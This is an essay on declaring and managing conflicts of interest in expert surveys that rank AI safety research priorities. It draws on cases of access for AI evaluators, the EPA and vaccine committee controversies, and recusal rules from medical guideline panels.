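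**Restrictive agreements.** Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies generally hold their scientists to extensive non-disclosure agreements and require approval of their work before publication. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing staff sign a lasting non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Organisers should ask experts about terms that limit criticism or give a company control over publication, because ordinary promises to protect trade secrets are so common that declaring them reveals little. Some agreements forbid people from revealing that the agreement exists, so the form needs an "I can't answer" option, which organisers should treat as a possible restriction.

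A partner's salary supports the expert's whole household, so the form needs to record the relationship and the partner's employer. It doesn't need the partner's name, since the partner hasn't agreed to take part in the survey. The EU requires applicants to tell relatives that their details may be published.

Social ties are also close in AI safety. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. METR also works in a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that audit rules would treat auditors as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. A question about every friendship would be intrusive and nearly impossible to answer consistently, so the table covers personal ties only within the household and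 leaves others to the open question.

Some critics also want to know about experts' beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A declaration should cover paid posts, board seats and public campaigns connected with such a movement, but not whether someone agrees with it. If the form asked about agreement, organisers could use it to exclude people whose opinions they dislike.

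**Authorship.** Most people who rate an area will have published on it, so if the form asked only about publications, nearly everyone would give the same answer. Proposing the agenda, or endorsing it on an earlier panel, is a stronger commitment than publishing on the area. Organisers can fill in this part of the declaration from publication records and ask the expert to correct it, which saves time and catches accidental omissions.

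### Privileged access and paid evaluation

Losing access can end a research project as surely as losing a grant, as social media researchers have already found. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta chose academics with existing ties to the company to lead a study of the 2020 US election and had to approve every experiment. The study's outside observer called this arrangement "independence by permission".

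In AI, some evaluators now have access to developers' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six with equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both that article and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) report that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish.

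METR had previously worked on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. They say it made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. This is a good model for a declaration because it describes both the company's power over the review and how it used that power.

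An evaluator can also have privileged access without working at the company's offices. OpenAI says that outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4 launched. Because the terms of access can vary, the form should record who can withdraw access and who can change or delay a publication.

By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to fit to that standard. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many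 other clients, so it may not depend on this money, but it also helps businesses adopt AI and gains if they trust the technology. A survey participant from Accenture should declare both the firm's payments from Anthropic and its AI adoption business, even if they work on neither.

Gyges thinks METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The opposing argument is that evaluators miss the most serious problems unless they are embedded, with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an outside evaluator of AI models, was trying to become an embedded one when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point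 about timing seems right.

For a survey, both arguments support asking experts to declare their access rather than rejecting them for it. The most useful question is probably what share of an expert's current work would stop if the developer withdrew that access. Some experts will refuse to answer because even the existence of an early test is confidential, so they should be able to declare "access I can't describe".

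### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees have even more to lose than outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

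The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

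Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but a colleague who receives a survey about their employer's risks may now worry more about giving a critical answer. Survey teams should find out whether employees need permission to take part and whether the employer will see their answers first. They should also tell employees not to include confidential information in written comments, since anonymity wouldn't excuse a breach of contract.

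### A completed form

Ines Kallberg is an invented university lecturer, and Corvane and Tessol are invented frontier developers. The survey, held in December 2026, ranks 20 areas of safety research for funders.

| Question | Kallberg's answer |
|---|---|
| Current employer | University; leads an interpretability group of six |
| Developer employment or consulting | Research engineer at Corvane until June 2024 |
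| Shares and options | Vested Corvane shares worth $100,000 to $500,000; none unvested |
| Company grants | $80,000 from Corvane to her group, 2025 to 2026 |
| Computing credits | About $40,000 from Tessol, through a scheme open to all academics |
| Privileged access | Internal activity of an unreleased Corvane model; one of four projects would stop without it |
| Paid evaluation work | None |
| Philanthropic grants | A listed foundation pays half of one researcher's salary, about 8 percent of the group's budget; declared voluntarily |
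| Expected employment | No applications or talks |
| Restrictive agreements | Corvane can review papers about its model for 30 days; no limit on criticism |
| Family and household | Partner works in sales at Tessol |
| Authorship | Co-wrote a 2025 interpretability agenda; ranked the same area in an earlier survey |
| Anything else | Unpaid adviser to a group that campaigns for licensing AI models |

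An ordinary list of participants would list Kallberg only as a university lecturer. Her form shows strong interests in interpretability and in any question about Corvane's safety. Most of what she declared matters much less if she is rating research on biological weapons. Assessors should therefore check each interest against each group of questions, rather than label her conflicted or unconflicted for the whole survey.

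A form this long suits a Delphi panel whose members have agreed to several rounds of work. In a large one-round survey, it could drive away people willing to spend only ten minutes answering. A short version could have yes-or-no questions on developer pay, shares, research support or access, discussions about jobs, restrictive agreements and authorship. Participants should complete either version before the organisers confirm their place, and update it before each new round.

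### Keeping declarations apart from answers

Experts may not answer honestly if their names are attached, but a declaration without a name is hard to check. A survey team can solve this by keeping the two in separate files:

1. A records officer who takes no part in the analysis collects and checks the forms, then gives each participant a random code.
2. Participants enter the code in the survey instead of their name, and use the same one in every round.
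3. The officer reduces each form to a few broad categories, such as "paid by a developer within three years", and sends the analysts only the codes and categories.
4. The analysts compare the groups' answers and publish results only for groups of at least ten.
5. The officer destroys the list that links names to codes once the team has finished its corrections.

The minimum has to apply to the people left over as well as to the group being described. Suppose a survey reports that its 40 respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent on average, and that the 39 who don't work for a developer put it at 29 percent. Anyone can then work out the remaining person's answer:

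40 × 30 − 39 × 29 = 69 percent.

The threshold of ten is a judgement and won't always keep individual answers private. If all ten developer employees give the same answer, their average reveals what each of them thinks, so the analysts should withhold it. Combining categories can also identify people, because a panel may have only one civil servant who owns shares in a developer, so the analysts shouldn't receive job titles, exact sums or company names.

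In small surveys, these rules will prevent most comparisons. Some areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had only three or four ratings, so a breakdown by employer would have exposed individuals. The team could still have reported how many of the 53 respondents had each type of interest.

A panel can also publish a list of its members' names and main interests without their answers, as Saeri and colleagues could have done. Members who would get in trouble with an employer for taking part should be able to stay off the list and appear only in the totals.

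### Whether disclosure can backfire

Some psychologists argue that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of coins in jars seen only briefly and from a distance. Student advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers told some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

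| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00. Estimators also discounted the advice more, with the gap between the advice and their estimates growing from $3.35 to $6.02. This $2.67 increase was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, and estimators earned less than they did without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning, and because they wanted to make up for the discount they expected.

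The advisers were students with no professional reputation at stake, and they couldn't turn down the incentive. Later experiments changed some of these conditions. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure restrained self-serving advice when recipients could punish the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict, and more of them did so when they expected it to be disclosed. AI researchers can sometimes avoid a conflict by selling shares, but they can't avoid one that comes from a past job.

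Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving advice to follow it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people sometimes followed advice they distrusted because refusing it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private. An anonymous survey meets both conditions if a records officer handles the forms and readers never deal with individual experts.

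The risk that experts exaggerate after declaring an interest is harder to rule out. A survey team could test for it by reminding a random half of its participants about their declarations just before they answer. Few AI surveys are large enough to detect a modest effect, but several teams could use the same reminder and pool their results.

Readers may also ignore declared interests. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and withheld them from others. The declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of the papers. Survey teams therefore can't rely on readers to correct for bias after seeing a published list of interests. They should use the declaration forms to decide which experts may rate which items.

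## Choosing the chair, the funder and the overseers

Declaration forms can show which experts have an interest in an item, but other people write the items, invite the experts and summarise their answers. On a guideline panel, the chair holds much of this power, so medical conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for that role.

### Why chairs face the strictest rules

A chair often chooses or approves the other members, helps decide which clinical questions to ask, runs the discussion, and suggests a wording when members can't agree. On a 15-person panel, each member has one vote, but the chair can also influence the other 14.

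*Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* (Lenzer, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) warns that a chair with a conflict of interest can fill a panel with people who already share the chair's view. These panellists need not have ties to a company, so their declarations would show no conflicts even if their selection had settled the outcome. The paper cites a survey in which 71 percent of chairs and 90.5 percent of co-chairs had financial conflicts. It proposes that panellists declare their beliefs about a treatment when they are nominated and again at the end. Readers could often check these declarations against the panellists' publications.

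Lenzer picked the co-authors and the working group for their known concerns about bias in guidelines, so the group warning about stacked committees was somewhat like a stacked committee itself. The argument holds regardless of who makes it, but the group's list of warning signs for readers reflects agreement among like-minded people. Lenzer and colleagues also admit that no evidence supports precise rules for a panel's composition.

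Other counts also suggest that conflicted chairs are common. *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan* covers ten guidelines from 2016 to 2020, and drug companies had paid the chairs of all ten. Chairs and vice-chairs received an average of $118,450 over the five years, compared with $44,593 for other authors. *Management of financial conflicts of interests in clinical practice guidelines in Germany* found that only six of 67 guidelines had coordinators and lead authors who were all free of financial conflicts. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors of the American Academy of Ophthalmology* found that six of 30 guideline chairs and co-chairs disclosed ties, while companies reported paying 21. Some of those payments were trivial, and one chair received only $62 in total.

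Chairs are usually senior specialists, and companies pay senior specialists the most whether or not they chair anything. These figures therefore don't show that companies deliberately target chairs to gain influence. The strict rule is based on the chair's powers, which seems a sufficient reason for it.

Readers can't always find out who chaired a guideline panel. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* could identify the chair in only 50 of 110 guidelines. Only one guideline described how the chair's conflict might have influenced its recommendations.

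### A methodologist in the chair

The usual remedy is to give the chair, or a share of it, to a methodologist with no stake in the treatments. How much power this gives the methodologist varies. *Adaptation of WHO COVID-19 guidelines by Caribbean countries and territories* describes a panel with a clinical chair and a separate methods chair. On a rheumatoid arthritis panel for the Eastern Mediterranean, a rheumatologist and a methodologist ran the final meeting together, but only the rheumatologist voted. According to *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline for rheumatoid arthritis*, they also enforced a rule of "no strong advocacy", under which members could state their position but not keep repeating it or push it forcefully.

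Seven of the 36 policies that Brems and colleagues examined allow a conflicted co-chair if another co-chair has no conflicts. This gives little protection if the conflicted co-chair frames every question and the other only manages the schedule. The co-chair without conflicts should control the agenda and have the final say on wording.

Panels lose subject knowledge when they exclude conflicted chairs. For *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, Graham, Alderson and Stokes (2015) interviewed 14 senior staff and chairs involved in NICE guidelines. One staff member said that the people who know the most about a subject have the most conflicts, so the shortlist for chair often leaves out leaders in the field. NICE sometimes made such people ordinary members instead, because a member can leave the room more easily than a chair can. Another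 interviewee recalled a chair who felt vulnerable when two experts both had to leave during discussion of the same question.

A good lead for an AI survey might be someone who has run elicitations in climate science or nuclear safety. They would know how to write a fair question, but might not know that some respondents take "alignment" to mean following instructions and others take it to mean having good values. They might also miss when two research areas on the list are the same work under different names. A deputy from the field can catch these problems without having the final say.

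### Who controls the survey

An anonymous survey may have no chair, in which case the chair's power is split among the people who write the list of items, define "important", choose the sample and code the written comments. Traversy, Barnieh and colleagues (2021), in *Managing conflicts of interest in the development of health guidelines*, point out that conflicts can arise for anyone who takes part in developing a guideline, including the people who write its systematic reviews. Everyone with one of these four jobs should therefore complete the same declaration as the experts.

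How the list divides research areas can change which one wins. Suppose 100 experts each choose the most important of three areas. If 40 choose interpretability, 35 choose testing for dangerous capabilities, and 25 choose monitoring, interpretability wins. If the list had split interpretability into two items with 20 supporters each, testing would have won with the same 35 votes.

In a survey that asks for ratings, splitting a topic into several items can have the opposite effect, because five popular interpretability items could take five of the top ten places. Whoever decides how finely to divide the field can therefore change the ranking without changing anyone's answers.

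The unconflicted lead should control the list and base it on a published classification or a literature search. Specialists with different outlooks can suggest changes to it in writing. The team should publish a log of every item it added, merged or dropped, with the reason for each.

**The meaning of "important".** An area could be important because it might prevent a catastrophe this century, or because it would protect many people from fraud and discrimination in the next five years. Each definition favours the people who study that kind of harm. The organisation that will use the results should state what decision it has to make. The lead should then write the definition, test it on people who disagree about AI risk, and publish it before recruiting anyone. If the two groups can't accept one definition, the survey can ask about both and report two rankings.

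Ingold, Gomez and colleagues followed WHO's 2019 update of its HIV testing guideline in *Going into the black box* (2024). Their interviewees raised concerns that WHO staff sometimes choose "friends" or "naysayers" as panel members to influence recommendations. WHO had no formal, transparent procedure for choosing members, and about half of this panel had also served on the 2015 panel. The staff member who described the selection said the team had not picked its friends and thought it better to include likely opponents.

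A survey team can rely less on good intentions by giving a statistician a written rule for choosing whom to invite. The statistician might draw names at random from everyone who has published on the subject at certain conferences in the past three years, with a fixed share for each type of employer. People recommended by colleagues should go into the same pool, because inviting them directly tends to bring in the organisers' friends.

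**Written comments.** In a Delphi study, the experts may receive a summary of the comments, so the person who writes it can influence the next round. Two coders with no stake in the items should sort the comments independently, without knowing who wrote them, and report how often they agreed.

In *Delphi consensus study to develop guidelines for the management of adults with borderline personality disorder*, a protocol for emergency departments, an independent chair runs the final meeting, and the organisers may not change the agreed opinions afterwards. If the participants disagree significantly, the guideline prints their recommendations side by side.

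A small team may not have enough unconflicted people for all four jobs. If so, it should assign them first to the list of items and the sample. Other researchers can recode the comments later if the team can share them safely, but nobody can recover ratings for items the team left out or from experts it didn't invite.

### Philanthropic money and public views

A candidate for chair might take no money from developers but work at a nonprofit that depends on an AI safety foundation. One view is that this person has no conflict, because the foundation sells nothing and doesn't lose revenue if one research area ranks below another. Barring such candidates would also rule out much of the nonprofit sector, where a single foundation provides most of the money.

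The opposite view is that this tie matters especially in a survey of research priorities, because the foundation may already have backed some of the areas on the list and the candidate's next grant may depend on its opinion of them. Lenzer and colleagues consider industry money worse than personal bias because personal biases usually run in different directions, while industry money nearly always biases people in the same one. If one foundation funds most of a field, its preferences could have the same effect, even though it has no product to sell.

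The second view is more convincing for surveys that rank research areas, especially if the same foundation will use the results. The candidate could still lead a survey on a question in which the foundation has little at stake, such as how soon models will be able to do a certain task. Organisers can also set a stricter limit on conflicts for the chair than for everyone else. According to *Wound, pressure ulcer, and burn guidelines (2023)*, a Japanese panel on skin ulcers required its chair to be in the lowest category of conflicts but allowed up to half of the drafting committee to be in the next one. Organisers of an AI survey might require members to declare a foundation's support if it exceeds 10 percent of their salary, and require the chair to have none.

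Strong public views on AI risk are harder to judge. The National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* lists "intellectual preconceptions and previously stated positions" among the possible sources of bias in guidelines. A chair who has campaigned for a pause in AI development may find it hard to write a neutral question about pauses, and opponents of a pause may refuse to take part. But almost everyone who knows the subject has an opinion on it, and a chair who has never expressed one may have equally strong views that nobody can check.

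A workable rule is to bar candidates for chair who have taken a public position on the survey's question, but not those who only have a known general outlook. Someone who once gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in an interview shouldn't lead a survey on that probability, but could lead one on which safety tests are most reliable. Before the survey opens, the chair should also write down the results they expect, so that readers can compare them with the published results.

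### What a funder may do

The Institute of Medicine recommends that funders have no role in developing a guideline, but organisations apply this loosely. In the HIV testing update, donors helped set the guideline's scope, attended the panel's main meeting as observers, and reviewed the draft. These donors included funders of HIV programmes as well as of the guideline. Ingold and colleagues report that panel members welcomed the donors because donors pay for much of the testing in many countries. WHO staff disagreed about whether the rules allowed donors to take part, and two of the staff interviewed thought a guideline's funders should have no role, even as observers. The researchers saw no donor try to steer the panel, but donors could talk to members over coffee and dinner. The lead author works for Unitaid, a partnership that WHO hosts, and the researchers didn't interview any of the update's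 donors.

A firewall can also leave out the most important stage, the selection of the panel. A funder that can choose sympathetic experts has little need to edit their conclusions. *Clinical practice guideline on the use of single-operator cholangioscopy in the diagnosis* of bile duct problems, which covers examining the ducts with a small camera, was funded by a specialists' association whose own members sat on the panel. It states that the association's staff had no say in the questions or recommendations but supported the selection of the panel.

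For an AI survey, the grant agreement should cover each stage.

| Stage | The funder may | The funder may not |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | State the decision it has to make | Tie payment to the results |
| Items and definitions | Comment once, in writing, if it has no stake in the items | Add, remove or reword an item |
| Sample | Ask for a type of expertise | Suggest or veto individuals |
| Answers | Get the public data when everyone else does | See declarations or individual answers |
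| Report | Receive a copy shortly before publication | Edit, delay or stop it |

The second row departs from the Institute of Medicine's standard. A funder that plans to base its spending on a survey may notice that a question can't help it decide, and losing that advice could waste the whole study. But it is hard to refuse a comment from the organisation paying for the work, so the team should publish the funder's comments with its own replies, and the lead should be free to reject any or all of the comments.

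A frontier developer has a stake in almost every question about AI risk, so it shouldn't comment on the design of a survey it pays for. The same applies to a company that uses AI heavily, such as the bank that reviewed the design of Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. A foundation can comment on whether the format suits its decision, but not on how the survey describes areas it already funds.

### Setting up an oversight committee

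An oversight committee decides which declared interests are conflicts and what to do about them. Few guideline bodies have an independent one. *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development* (Morciano, Basevi and colleagues, 2016) examined 19 policies, 16 of which specified who reviews declarations. In 11 of those 16, the panel's chair or members did so. Only two organisations, WHO and the USPSTF, appeared to rely on a separate committee throughout, and the USPSTF's committee included the task force's own chair and vice-chair. Only four of the 19 policies gave a procedure and criteria for deciding whether an interest is a conflict.

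Three overseers are enough for most AI surveys. One could work in research ethics, one could be a survey specialist from another field, and one should know AI well enough to recognise that early model access is valuable. None of them should be on the survey team, answer the survey or work for the funder, and all three should publish their own declarations of interest. The host university could appoint them, because overseers chosen by the survey's lead may hesitate to find that the lead has a conflict.

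The committee should write its criteria before it sees any declarations, then apply them separately to each group of items. It should assess the lead, the item writers and the coders before the experts. Its decisions should be binding, because a lead who is short of experts will be tempted to ignore advice.

**Appeals.** An expert who disagrees with a decision should get the reasons in writing and have about ten days to reply. Someone who took no part in the decision should then review it. Under the policies that Morciano and colleagues studied, NICE sent disputes between a chair and members to a director, and a Colombian institute sent disagreements to an independent committee. An appeal has to finish before the first survey round, since reinstating an expert after the results are out does little good.

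The committee should keep a log of each interest, decision, reason and vote, using codes instead of participants' names. The published report can then state how many people the committee restricted, on which items and for what kind of interest, as long as the numbers are large enough to protect individuals. The log should also record any failure to declare an interest and the committee's response. Only two of the 19 medical policies set a penalty for failing to declare. For a survey, removing the person's answers on the affected items is probably enough.

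### The Environmental Protection Agency's bar on grant holders

Officials can also use conflict rules to remove advisers they don't want. In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with EPA research grants from all its advisory committees. The agency calculated that members of three of its boards had received up to $77 million in grants over the previous three years, according to DTN's *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated* (2020).

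The concern had some basis, since a scientist who depends on an agency's grants has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But a grant doesn't reward any particular conclusion about how harmful a pollutant is, whereas a job with the company that emits it might. The EPA put no comparable limits on industry representatives, as Gottlieb points out in *Big win in court! PSR Lawsuit Overturns EPA Limits On Scientific Advisory Boards* (2020), written for Physicians for Social Responsibility, the lead plaintiff in one of the lawsuits that followed. *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) reports that the directive removed many academics from the committees, and that scientists who worked for or had ties to regulated industries replaced many of them. It was published by the Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic, which had filed briefs against the directive.

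Opponents relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit that represented some of them, explains that this law requires committees to be fairly balanced and protected against inappropriate influence from whoever appoints them. Reason's *Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously found the directive arbitrary and capricious in April 2020. A court in New York also threw out the directive that month. EPA (2020) said in June that it would not appeal the New York decision but maintained that it could still make new rules about grant holders.

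By then the ban had been affecting who sat on the committees for more than two years. The New York ruling stopped the EPA from using the policy again but didn't require it to reopen any committee's membership, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, so the scientists won in court but didn't get their seats back.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

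On 9 June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. In the Wall Street Journal, Kennedy accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest.

The evidence Kennedy cited was old. It included a congressional inquiry from 2000 into members' ties to vaccine makers and a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, who found omissions in 97 percent of disclosure forms. That report covered advisers across the CDC, and an omission on a form isn't necessarily a conflict. But the inspector general also found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64 percent of the advisers, so the complaint had once had some basis.

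Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Their count relies on members' own declarations, so it would miss undeclared conflicts. But of the 19 organisations whose policies Morciano and colleagues studied, the committee was one of only two that required members to sell conflicting investments. The health secretary's office was responsible for reviewing declarations when members joined, so the department could have dealt with any remaining conflicts one by one.

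Kennedy named eight replacements two days after the dismissal. Reuters reported that two of them had been paid to serve as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Such payments are also a financial interest. In March 2026, a federal judge in Boston suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and the new committee's votes, finding that Kennedy had probably broken the law on advisory committees.

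### Safeguards against misuse

The organisers of an AI survey have far less power than a cabinet secretary, but they could make the same mistakes. A rule against "anyone with industry funding" could exclude academics with small company grants but allow consultants who sell safety tests. A rule against "advocates" could exclude mainly the developers' critics. Before adopting a rule, the oversight committee should count how many people from each type of employer it would exclude. If nearly all of them are on one side of a dispute, the committee should check whether the rule treats equally strong interests on the other side the same way.

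The committee should also judge people individually, on interests they have now. Kennedy dismissed 17 people as a group, relying on findings that were at least 15 years old. The committee should exclude someone only if it can name the interest and the items it affects.

Whoever removes an expert should have no say in choosing the replacement. Pruitt and Kennedy both had power over removals and replacements, which gave them a way to change the advice. A survey team can avoid this by drawing a reserve list at random when it draws the main sample. The next person of the same type on the list then fills the vacancy, after passing the same checks as the person who left.

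## Deciding who may discuss, rate and vote

An expert with a conflict can often stay on a panel and give up only part of the role. A specialist who owns shares in a drug company may be the only member who knows why a trial of one of its drugs failed, and can explain this to the others without voting on that drug. The oversight committee has to decide how much each conflicted person may do on each item.

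### Grades of participation

Guideline panels use roughly four grades of participation. The least restrictive is full participation, in which people declare an interest and then discuss and vote like everyone else. The panel that wrote *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a European guideline approved in November 2025, told members about each other's relevant conflicts so that they could consider these when someone spoke. It saw no need to stop anyone voting, but members did not assess the quality of their own studies.

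Under the next grade, people join the discussion but don't vote. The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* on gallbladder inflammation makes members with significant conflicts "external advisors". They help the panel interpret the evidence but don't discuss or vote on the final recommendations. An auditor checks that the panel follows the rule.

A stricter grade keeps experts off the panel and lets them give only written evidence, by answering the panel's questions or commenting on drafts. Traversy and colleagues compare these advisers to engineers who testify in a dispute over a building contract, where the judge doesn't need to be an expert in construction. But a judge hears experts from both sides, and a panel rating AI research would have to do the same.

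The last grade is exclusion. Traversy and colleagues report that French law bars people with conflicts from working on health guidelines. Anyone who fails to disclose a relevant interest can face up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

A panel can apply a grade to the whole project or only to certain items. The Japanese *Clinical practice guideline for social anxiety disorder (2021)* took the vote away from any committee member in the highest of three bands of financial ties. The *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines on the prevention of venous thromboembolism in adults with trauma* removed panel members' votes only on recommendations related to clinical research they had led. Deciding item by item keeps more expertise on the panel, but someone has to check every member's interests against every item and make sure conflicted members abstain.

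### The ninth antithrombotic guideline

The best-documented attempt at this is the ninth edition of the American College of Chest Physicians' guideline on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent and treat blood clots. *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) sets out the plan.

Each of the 14 chapters had its own editor, a methodologist without conflicts who had primary responsibility for the recommendations. The deputy was a leading specialist, who might have conflicts. This reversed the usual order of seniority, since only one of the nine methodologists later studied was a full professor, compared with seven of the ten specialists. Conflicted members could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they could not take part in the final discussion or the vote on any recommendation their conflict concerned. The methodologist also had to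 stop conflicted members from pushing their views too hard while the panel discussed the evidence.

Intellectual conflicts counted as much as financial ones. Guyatt and colleagues, quoted in Johnson's *Intellectual Conflicts of Interest*, define intellectual conflicts broadly, to include research or commentary directly related to a recommendation. In practice, only authorship of original studies and peer-reviewed grants counted as important enough to restrict someone's participation.

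Even this narrower rule made a noticeable difference. Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, analysed 4,030 disclosures by 102 panellists about 431 recommendations. Thirty-seven of the panellists had an intellectual conflict serious enough to restrict them on at least one recommendation where they had no restricting financial conflict. This happened on only 63 of the recommendations. The median recommendation had no panellists with a restricting financial conflict and none with a restricting intellectual one. Many panellists disclosed no conflicts, while some disclosed many.

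The College had already turned down 13 of 150 nominees because of excessive financial conflicts, but it was less strict about its own funding. According to a funding note in *Approach to outcome measurement in the prevention of thrombosis*, one of the guideline's articles, the ninth edition received support from Bayer Schering Pharma and educational grants from four other drug companies, as well as public money.

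### How far panellists obeyed the rules

Neumann's doctoral thesis, *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2014), reprints two studies of how the plan worked. Guyatt supervised the thesis, and he and Akl co-wrote both studies, so the researchers were partly judging their own policy. This makes their unflattering results easier to believe.

In February 2011, 67 panellists met to settle questions left open in individual chapters of a guideline with 628 recommendations. They voted anonymously and electronically on nine disputed questions. The organisers repeatedly told people not to vote where they had a conflict, but had no way to stop them. The number of votes looked suspiciously high, so Neumann and colleagues surveyed the attendees, all of whom replied, and searched more than 1,400 of the attendees' publications for relevant conflicts.

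On each of seven of the questions, only one or two conflicted panellists abstained because of their conflict. The share who complied ranged from one in 19 to one in three. Across the seven votes, conflicted panellists had about 100 occasions to abstain and did so on eight.

On an eighth question, about specialised clinics for patients taking anti-clotting drugs, all 14 conflicted panellists abstained. This result is less impressive than it looks because the only conflicts counted were self-reported. The question didn't involve a particular product, and the search of publications found no conflicts. Embarrassment may also have encouraged abstention, since one attendee called out to the speaker during the discussion, "You are conflicted." The researchers found no conflicts on the ninth question.

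Panellists had declared the conflict, either on a form or in the later survey, in only 13 of the roughly 100 failures. The forms covered only each panellist's own chapter, but the conference voted on questions from several chapters. An AI survey team should therefore ask each person about their interests in every item they will be able to rate.

To see whether the improper votes mattered, Neumann and colleagues assumed that all of them had gone to the winning side. Even then, six of the eight results would have stood. One of the other two concerned long-term treatment of clots in patients without cancer, where drugs such as warfarin beat a type of heparin by ten votes. Fifteen conflicted panellists voted, but nine of them had ties only to heparin makers, which would have drawn them towards the losing side. The remaining vote, in which heparin beat a compression device combined with aspirin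 by nine votes, is harder to judge because half of the 18 conflicted voters had ties to makers of both drugs.

These results are mostly evidence against the honour system. Neumann and colleagues were developing software that would block votes from people who had declared a conflict, and they concluded that it would also need to search publications for undeclared conflicts.

Discussions were harder to control than votes. Six of the eight methodologists and six of the seven leading specialists interviewed thought the panels had applied the limits on discussion loosely. One methodologist described letting everyone keep commenting until more or less everybody was happy with a recommendation. Neumann adds that these discussions rarely had a clear final stage at which conflicted members could leave.

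### What the panellists thought

All ten leading specialists were sceptical of the conflict-of-interest policy before work on the guideline began. Afterwards, six favoured it and four still had major reservations. Every methodologist thought intellectual conflicts could cause bias, but only five of the ten specialists agreed. One called the idea "just crap" and said it was there only for show.

Some specialists also complained, fairly, that the policy overlooked the methodologists' own intellectual interests, since they had written systematic reviews and invested their careers in GRADE. Neumann accepts that a broader definition would have restricted some of them, and suggests it may be better to include people with opposing views than to exclude everyone with an intellectual conflict.

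Some specialists felt so cut off that they never became fully involved, even though the panels seldom enforced the restrictions. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the mere threat of losing influence may have upset people. If so, a survey team will lose much of its experts' goodwill as soon as it announces a recusal rule, so it might as well enforce the rule.

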